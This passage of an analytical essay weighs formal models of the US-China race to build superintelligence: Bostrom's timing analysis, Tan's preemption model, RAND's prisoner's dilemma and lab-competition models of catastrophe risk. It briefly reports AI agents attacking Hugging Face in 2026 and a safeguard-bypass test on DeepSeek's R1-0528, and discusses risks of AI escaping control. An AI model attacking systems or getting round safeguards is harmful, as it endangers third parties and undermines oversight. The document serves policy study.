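Aschenbrenner and Anthropic make a third claim, that democracies would build advanced AI more safely. If so, an American victory might reduce the chances of both subordination and catastrophe, and racing would have no downside. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would let the United States spend months on safety at a critical moment, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly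 malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

These figures concern the misuse of existing models and are much weaker evidence that American companies could control a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to an American company, OpenAI. A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. Amodei thinks another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but in May 2026 Anthropic said only that American models were estimated to be at least several months ahead. If the lead is shorter than the time needed for that work, the United States would fall behind by taking that long unless China also slowed down, whether by agreement or because of chip controls.

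The last two claims are also in tension. An advocate of racing can't easily say that it matters greatly who builds superintelligence but hardly matters how fast they build it. If a developer's care makes a large difference to safety, haste should too, because it leaves less room for care.

China's response could change the numbers further. If China also fears subordination, it may speed up in response to an American race. Suppose racing then cut the chance of subordination by only 25 percentage points and raised the chance of catastrophe by 20. Ignoring the small value of victory, racing would be worthwhile only if catastrophe were less than 1.25 times as bad as subordination, compared with five times before.

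## The view that the losses are finite and can be worth risking

Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. Without such a change, a cautious state can't preserve its people's present lives for long, although the comparisons so far have assumed it could. If advanced AI could bring that change, going without it is also a losing outcome, and even a gamble that might kill everyone could be worth taking.

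The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares AI development to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. The patient may die on the operating table but would otherwise die of the disease, and success would bring many more years in better health.

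On this view, people who focus on the worst outcome give it too much weight for two reasons. They treat extinction as an unlimited loss, but a person alive today would lose their remaining years, about 40 on average. They also measure the prize in consumption, which adds less value the more a person already has. Years of healthy life need not lose value in this way, since a good year at 150 might be worth as much as one at 50. Bostrom notes that Jones and the economist Robert Hall made a similar point in 2007 to explain why societies spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer.

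### A worked case: 40 years or 400

Suppose a person can expect to live 40 more years without advanced AI. With it, they can expect 400 more, unless the AI kills everyone at once, which has probability x. If all years count equally, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − x) × 400 is more than 40, or when x is below 90%.

That figure depends on counting a year in the distant future as fully as next year. Many people don't. Suppose they discount later years at a yearly rate ρ, and that extra years also lose value as a life gets longer, which a CRRA curve over years of life can represent. If the yearly chance of dying is constant (1 in 40 without AI, 1 in 400 with it), the break-even risk is

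1 − [(1/400 + ρ) / (1/40 + ρ)]^(1−γ).

Here γ measures aversion to risks over length of life, so it can differ from the γ for consumption. This γ must be below 1, because otherwise no risk of immediate death would be acceptable.

| How the person values years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 90% |
| Later years discounted at 1.5% a year | 56% |
| Discounted at 3% | 41% |
| Discounted at 5% | 30% |
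| No discounting, γ = 0.26 | 82% |
| No discounting, γ = 0.8 | 37% |
| Discounted at 3%, γ = 0.26 | 32% |
| Discounted at 3%, γ = 0.8 | 10% |

If people discount the future, a longer life doesn't justify the higher break-even risks. With a 3% discount rate and γ at 0, even immortality would raise the break-even risk only from 41% to 45%. Discounting caps the value of a long life, much as a γ above 1 caps the value of consumption. So added years of life are exempt from the usual argument about diminishing value only for people who care about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

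Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26, taken from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. That may be too low for gambles this large. A γ of 0.26 implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years. Someone who would accept the flip only for at least 1,280 years has a γ of about 0.8. No one has observed people choosing between death and centuries of life, so it's hard to say which figure is more accurate.

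A higher quality of life after AI would have the opposite effect. If life were twice as good as it is now, the last figure in the table would rise from 10% to about 22%.

### Bostrom's results

Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that AI would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and all years count equally, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

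Developers can also wait, however, and most of the paper is about how long. Safety research lowers the risk each year, while ordinary deaths continue. With all years counted equally, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI (1/40 and 1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. At that point, waiting any longer would cost as much through ordinary deaths as it would save by making AI safer. If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, the launch should come when it reaches 18.6%. If they halve it every year, the launch should wait until it reaches 3.4%, because each year of waiting achieves more.

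Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, a γ of 0.26 and a life after AI that is twice as good as life now. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these best delays, where the columns show the risk of an immediate launch:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | never launch |
| 1% | no delay | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
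| 10% | no delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

On this view, anyone who thinks the risk is high and safety progress moderate should want to wait roughly a decade rather than rush. But even then, if safety improves by 10% a year, a launch with an initial risk of 50% or 80% would go ahead with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

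Raising the quality of life after AI shortens the delays up to a point. Once the future is attractive enough, the delays depend mainly on the chance of reaching it, so making it a thousand times better changes them little.

Bostrom also considers the case where safety progress speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can learn from safety tests during the pause, they should use the results to decide when to end it. Bostrom warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

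### How much of the gain survives a delay

The best delay can be short even when a much longer one would reduce life expectancy very little. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the simplest case, in which all years count equally and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best delay is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years instead gives 1,008 years, 90% as much, and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%. Someone who cared even modestly about anything beyond their own lifespan would probably prefer to wait.

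Delay does harm some people more than others. Many 80-year-olds would die during an 11-year wait that a healthy 20-year-old could expect to survive. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favor launching sooner. This assumes that they would receive the treatment. The break-even risk is zero for anyone who couldn't get it because of its price or because a hostile government controlled it.

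Waiting would also do less harm if ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, slowed ageing first. Bostrom agrees, and gives an example in which age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, as another forum commenter complained, and his main results assume it doesn't happen.

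### Who counts, and who decides

Leaving out future people makes an enormous difference. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's earlier claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. By that measure, no benefit to the present generation could justify a 20% risk of extinction if waiting would lower it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

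In replies to critics on the forum, Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside others, and that governments act more in line with it than with a concern for everyone who might ever live. One commenter supports him with a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But people can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether there are any, and the 11-year example shows that a small amount of concern can change the answer a lot.

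Another objection applies even if only living people count. The calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second outcome, and the first is arguably worse because it might leave nobody alive. Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. But the paper's table of these risk limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and later versions of the model still add up gains and losses in much the same way.

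Häggström also objects that the paper does not address consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas a developer that launches superintelligence chooses for everybody. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to support the launch, and he suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Replying to a similar complaint on the forum, Bostrom said that one can work out what is in people's interests without settling who should decide.

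The losses are finite in Bostrom's model, where the worst outcome is death, which counts as zero. He leaves out futures in which people live on in conditions worse than death, for example as the permanent servants of whoever controls the AI. If such futures are likely enough, the loss from a bad launch is larger than the years people would otherwise have had, and every break-even figure falls.

### Arriving sooner and arriving first

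The argument so far does not depend on which country builds the AI. If the treatments would reach everyone, a patient in Ohio or Sichuan would gain as much from a foreign superintelligence as from a domestic one. Bostrom's paper sets aside whether the leading country's citizens would benefit more. Longer life is therefore a reason to race only if racing would bring the treatments sooner, or if a victorious rival would withhold them.

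In the 40-or-400 case, delaying the treatments by a year reduces life expectancy by about 9 years, because 2.5% of people die in the meantime and the rest live only one year longer. Each percentage point of extinction risk reduces it by 4 years. So if AI were otherwise safe, bringing it forward by a year would justify adding no more than about 2.25 percentage points of risk. If racing raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%, it would have to bring the treatments forward by more than 5 years, or about 7 years with a 3% discount rate.

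Competition also makes Bostrom's preferred pause harder. In one of his scenarios, AI with a 20% risk is available immediately and the best pause is about 16 months. That would cut the risk to roughly 10%, while about 3% of people would die of ordinary causes. But Amodei thinks American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, which is shorter than this pause. A leader willing to give up just under four months of its lead could still complete the first and most productive part of the pause, which lowers the risk to about 14%. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new controls and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors to check compliance.

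He is more wary of longer halts, because development might move to secret programmes or less cooperative states, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Supporters of speed can fairly stress the risk of a permanent ban. In the 40-or-400 case, a 10% chance that a pause never ends lowers expected lifespan by 36 years, as much as adding 9 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A state that cares about its people's lifespans therefore has reason to want a pause with a definite end, and to worry about whether its rivals would use the time to make AI safer or to catch up.

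## Whether one side's restraint lowers the risk of a shared catastrophe

A pause by one side adds little safety if rivals keep building. The earlier examples assumed a value for b, the amount by which one side's racing raises the chance of a shared catastrophe. Formal models of the race show what b depends on. In some of them b is zero, so the prospect of a catastrophe, however severe, gives a state no reason to hold back alone.

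In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the most capability left after subtracting its effort on safety. The chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was, so a losing team's care does nothing to reduce it. In the model, hostility between teams makes disaster more likely. Better information about rivals can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can win by being less careful. But the model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it can't show when rivals would agree not to build it.

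### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the last moment of a race, when two states are both able to deploy advanced AI. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, a state's two options are worth

deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

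let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D.

A state that waits wins nothing, but it suffers just as much if the rival's AI escapes control. The term −(1 − π)D therefore appears in both lines, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

With an 85% chance of safety and a deployment cost of 1, a state should deploy first once the prize is worth more than about 1.2. But for deployment to leave the state better off than if nobody deployed, the prize must be worth more than 18.8 if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, or 178 if the loss would be 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it rush to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off. A worse catastrophe widens this range but does not make states slower to deploy.

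In Tan's race, waiting offers no protection. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit companies that stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

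Tan's states are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes. The cancellation doesn't depend on this. Replace the values with utilities, leaving out the cost of deploying, and the options become

deploy first: π × u(victory) + (1 − π) × u(catastrophe)

let the rival deploy first: π × u(subordination) + (1 − π) × u(catastrophe).

The difference is π × [u(victory) − u(subordination)], which is positive for anyone who would rather win than lose. Risk aversion affects its size but never its sign. Diminishing marginal utility made victory barely better than a settlement in the running example, but that is no help here because Tan's states have no settlement to choose. (If a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, both options are worth minus infinity and expected utility can't rank them.)

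### What the cancellation depends on

The catastrophe terms cancel because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same time and with the same risk. If any of these assumptions fails, the two terms differ and the size of D matters again.

One side's restraint can lower the risk of catastrophe if the rival is not certain to deploy. If there is an 80% chance that the rival will deploy, and AI carries a 15% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, holding back lowers the risk from 15% to 12%. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as victory is good, avoiding those 3 percentage points of risk is worth three times as much as victory.

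In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, but the comparison uses the same date for both states. If the leader holds back, its rival may need another year to catch up. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the rival uses the results, the risk falls from 15% to 13.5% in that year.

The assumption of equal risk is the hardest to defend, because a race changes how people build the technology. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time and money for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. They also fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. If joining a race makes both sides hastier, a state that stays out lowers the risk even when its rival goes ahead.

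The similarity of the competing systems may also matter. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are closely correlated, but also that a company may delay to learn from a rival's experience. Learning from a rival is a good reason to wait only if the rival's failure would be survivable.

### The saviour premium

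Many people in the race don't think the risk is the same whoever wins. They think they would be more careful than their rivals. Tan shows that this belief makes them keener to race. Write π_self for the chance that a state's own AI would be safe and π_rival for the same chance with the rival's. The advantage of deploying first is then

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80%, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the premium is 10. If deploying means a loss of 1, the state should deploy first even if winning were worth nothing to it. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

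The premium expresses as a formula Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's argument that democracies would build AI more safely. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, but they can't both be right. Also, π_self should be the safety of an AI built in a hurry to beat the rival, which may be well below what the same developers could achieve with more time. If haste lowered π_self to 70% while the rival's safety stayed at 80%, the premium would be −10 and would count against racing.

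### When a joint pause is stable

The cancellation concerns a state whose rival is going ahead. It leaves open whether both could hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines that question. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. When both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of coming first. A country that keeps to normal speed while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

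Suppose winning the race is worth A and losing it is worth B. Two countries have equal chances of winning if both hold back, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins with probability x. A country that accelerates alone then gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but takes on an expected loss of c from the added risk of catastrophe. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, neither wants to break a joint agreement to hold back. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24, so an agreement is stable if the expected loss exceeds 24. A 15% chance of losing more than 160 would be enough.

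But a country that believes the other will accelerate still does best to accelerate too, since it incurs c either way. Tan's cancellation therefore also appears in the RAND model. Tan assumes the rival is racing, on the grounds that the race has already begun, while Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose whether to accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round whether to accelerate, until artificial general intelligence arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best while the technology seems far off, because a country that cheats still has many rounds of cooperation to lose. Once either country succeeds, the game ends and nobody can punish the cheating. The threat also requires that the two countries earn more from ordinary AI when both go slowly than when both accelerate, which is doubtful.

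*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses fewer symbols to argue for a joint pause. Winning with a safe AI is worth W, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −L, and a catastrophe is worth −D. The chance that the winner loses control is q. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. One side's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
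|---|---|---|
| This side pauses | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
| This side builds | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD |

If the rival pauses, building is worse than pausing once the risk of catastrophe, q, exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. That threshold is 10% when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad. The essay is a reply to the claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is far above 50%. That claim would be close to true only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

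The loser's payoff, L, does not appear in this condition because a state considering breaking a joint pause compares the pause only with winning. The essay concludes that fear of losing can't turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma, and that the hard part of an agreement is verification and assurance.

### When trusting a rival is prudent

Assurance is where L comes back in. A state has to decide whether to pause before it knows what its rival will do, and if it guesses wrong it may become the loser. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to pause or build. Averaging across each row of the table, the two options are worth

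pause: ½ × [−(1 − q)L − qD]

build: ½ × [(1 − q)W − qD] + ½ × [(1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD].

Pausing is the better choice when

qD/(1 − q) > 1.5W + 0.5L.

With W = 1 and D = 9, a joint pause is stable at any risk above 10%. But a state that sees only a 50% chance of its rival pausing should pause only if the risk exceeds 18% when losing is as bad as winning is good (L = 1), or 40% when losing is as bad as a catastrophe (L = 9). Between 10% and these higher thresholds, two states could keep an agreement to pause, but neither would be wise to start one at those odds.

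A state may of course be more confident than that. If t is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is better when

t/(1 − t) > (1 − q)(W + L) / (2[qD − (1 − q)W]).

The table gives the confidence a state needs, again with W = 1 and D = 9.

| Risk of catastrophe | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 77% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 40% | 17% | 29% | 50% |

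People who dread subordination can therefore agree that both sides would keep to a joint pause and still refuse to pause first. Good inspection does more to change their minds than a more frightening account of the catastrophe, unless that account also raises their estimate of q or D by a lot.

Diminishing marginal utility makes a joint pause easier to keep, but it does less to justify pausing when the other side might not. In the running example, suppose that both sides get the settlement if they both pause, that subordination means today's living standard, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as subordination. With log utility, the joint pause is stable at any risk of catastrophe above 8%, and a side that sees a 50% chance of the other pausing is wise to pause if the risk is above 28%. At γ = 2, the first threshold drops to 0.5%, because victory is worth little more than a settlement.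 The second drops only to about 20%, because it depends mostly on how subordination compares with catastrophe.

The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In the comments, its author accepts that if a loser's AI could also escape control, each side might do best to pause whatever the other did, because its pause would remove one source of danger.

### Holding back while the rival races

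Roussel and colleagues describe another way one side's restraint could lower the risk, even if the other side shows none. In their model, a state that pauses is slower but may still finish first, and if it does, there is no catastrophe.

How often a pausing state wins depends on how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When there is little uncertainty, the side with even a small advantage nearly always wins. Roussel and colleagues represent this uncertainty by σ. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states and shows how large the harm from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before a state should pause.

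| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races | Chance of beating a racer while pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 18% |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 32% |
| Loser keeps 30%, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 18% |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". On the figures in the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (Preemption). If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause (Trust). If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whether or not they trust each other (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time at equal speeds and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is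 good, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

Restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe far more when it comes from a clear leader than from one of two equal states. When two equal states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and if one of them pauses, it falls only to about 12%. If a state with an 88% chance of winning pauses, it still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. These figures overstate the benefit of restraint because they assume that a state which pauses and then wins has made its AI perfectly safe.

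### How much one lab can achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what one lab's restraint would achieve during an AI takeoff, the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper models three competing labs, each of which adds a third of the danger. More capable AI and faster progress both increase the danger, but safety research gradually reduces the danger from each. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

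When the labs race, each puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, the labs would put only 0.06% of their computing power into making models more capable. The takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. Even a common rule that could lengthen the takeoff by no more than 12 months would lower the chance to 47%.

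If just one lab adopts the 0.06% limit, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would bring. The other two labs slow down somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on their response, because removing most of one lab's share of the danger would lower the chance to about 61% even if the others carried on as before.

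That result follows from the assumption that each lab adds its own risk. Comparing this model with the others shows that the effect of one side's restraint depends heavily on where the risk comes from.

| How the risk arises | All race | One holds back | All hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first AI matters, and whoever holds back can't win | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Only the first AI matters, and one of two equal states holds back but may still win | 15% | 12% | 0% |
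| Only the first AI matters, and a clear leader holds back but may still win | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| Each of three labs adds its own danger | 75% | 57% | 6% |

Gan attributes most of the racing to competition for a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. This figure is illustrative rather than measured, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that labs would put half their computing power into research.

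In the model, rules that make labs more careful without limiting their speed reduce the risk less than rules that do both. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no terms on pace. Gan calculates that if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if labs didn't respond to the extra safety by racing faster. With the same 25% share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

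Anthropic's delay of its next model by at least six weeks is a small real example of one lab holding back. In December 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Based on Gan's figures, slowing the whole industry by that much would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.2 percentage points. The delay could lower the risk much more only if it persuades other companies to slow down too.

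### Whether rivals slow down in response

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that can convincingly commit to moving more carefully gives its competitors a reason to do the same, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds a weaker response that depends on the size of the prize. When one lab shows a small amount of restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab would keep, and speed up if it is small.

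*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race in which the danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further. If two companies are level and one stops, the risk stays the same until the other stops too, so one company's restraint helps only as a signal to its rival. When the risk is high enough, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can immediately see what the other is doing, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and follow.

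This logic is weaker when each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped, because both may then race until disaster strikes. If each company suspects strongly enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may or may not avoid disaster, and better monitoring can make things worse at first by tempting each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

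*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models a race in which companies can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a catastrophe is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Only a pause by the leader therefore lowers the risk directly. If the danger is low, the companies always race. If it is high, holding back is the only stable pattern among those Fudenberg and Koh describe. In between, either racing or holding back can last. Holding back becomes harder when companies can hide what they have built, because one that cheats can gain a long lead before the others respond. The companies in this model lose only their profits in a catastrophe, so owners who also cared about everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

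This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that information about rivals can be dangerous, but teams in that model choose their level of safety once, so learning that they are behind can only tempt them to cut corners. Companies that can keep adjusting may also learn that a rival has slowed, and slow down themselves. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects. A leader could work on safety while its rival was far behind, but near the end of the race a laggard could see that defeat was close and deploy recklessly.

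In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, which suggests that one side's restraint can encourage the other's. But players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The experiment is only modest evidence that states would behave the same way, because the players were volunteers in a game.

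Tan also predicts that "warning shots", accidents short of an existential disaster, won't slow the race because the winner will still take everything. Events in 2026 are some evidence against this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. But supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, and none of this shows how Chinese developers would respond.

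### Where the probabilities come from

None of these models measures how much racing adds to the risk. Tan and the RAND researchers represent the risk as a variable and don't assign it a value. The August 2026 essay relies on public statements by company leaders, including estimates of 10% or more from Amodei and Musk. Its nine-to-one ratio between catastrophe and victory is the author's own judgment.

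Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk from racing on surveys. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while the median estimate for extinction itself was around 5%. In an earlier survey, respondents put the chance that the results of advanced AI would be bad or extremely bad at 31%. Respondents gave their views of AI in general and were not asked to compare a race with a pause, so the idea that racing carries a 15% risk and pausing carries none is Roussel and colleagues' own.

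Gan's 75% is also a judgment, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It assumes a takeoff at full speed, so it should be higher than an estimate that allows for caution. Gan's lower case uses 25%, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 as the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. A common rule would still help a great deal in that case, reducing the risk to about 4%. Gan couldn't make the model reproduce the assumed race if the risk at full speed was below about 12%, so the model is of limited use to anyone who accepts the survey medians of 5% to 10%.

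These differences are large enough to reverse the advice. With the essay's payoffs (W = 1, D = 9 and L = 1), each side does better to build at a 5% risk, whatever the other does. At 15%, a joint pause is stable, but a state should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 33% at a 25% risk and to 4% at a 75% risk. If subordination is as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold at a 15% risk rises from 63% to 89%.

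## Where death, extinction and subjugation fall on a utility scale

Whether racing is advisable can depend on how much worse a catastrophe is than subordination, and so far this comparison has rested on an assumption. The CRRA curve could help replace that assumption because it gives a value to every level of consumption, but on its own it has no sensible value for death, which a catastrophe may cause.

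### Utility near zero consumption

For any γ of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero, so the simplest approach, treating ruin as zero consumption, gives ruin no finite utility. Each halving of consumption lowers log utility (γ = 1) by 0.69, however little is left, and at γ = 2 each halving lowers utility by twice as much as the one before.

The results are strange well before consumption reaches zero. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, points out that someone with γ = 2 would choose a certain two cents over a coin flip between one cent and a million dollars, if those sums were all they had. In the running example with γ = 2, a one-in-a-million chance of living on a ten-thousandth of today's consumption (about $4 a year for an average American) would cancel the benefit of winning 100 instead of settling for 50.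 If ruin means zero consumption, any chance of it outweighs any prize, so racing is never worthwhile.

That argument also counts against settling, since a broken promise, a war or a pandemic could ruin a state that settles. Racing and settling then both score minus infinity, so expected utility can't rank them.

The same reasoning leads to absurd conclusions elsewhere. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000).

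### Whether a loss can be infinitely bad

Expected utility theory normally excludes infinite losses by assuming continuity. Suppose someone prefers victory to a settlement, and a settlement to ruin. The continuity axiom requires that there be some lottery between victory and ruin that they value exactly as much as the settlement, so a small enough chance of ruin must be worth taking. If ruin is infinitely bad, no such lottery exists, because any chance of ruin makes a lottery worse than the settlement.

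Some people seem to reject continuity in interviews but not in everyday life. Wakker describes the "standard gamble", in which health researchers offer a choice between, say, 20 healthy years for certain and a gamble that brings either a longer life or immediate death. Participants often refuse to take any risk of dying, yet nearly everyone accepts a small risk of death to drive somewhere.

Someone who gave absolute priority to avoiding ruin would have to choose whichever option made it less likely, even by one in a trillion, and use everything else only to break ties. This rule can at least rank racing against restraint, but the ranking depends on what counts as ruin. In the earlier insurance example, racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20% but lowers the total risk of catastrophe or subordination from 90% to 50%. Under this rule, the state should hold back if only catastrophe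 counts as ruin, but race if subordination counts too.

Economists more often put a limit on utility. The argument for a limit began with the St. Petersburg game, which involves large prizes rather than large losses. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this with log utility, which makes the game's expected utility finite.

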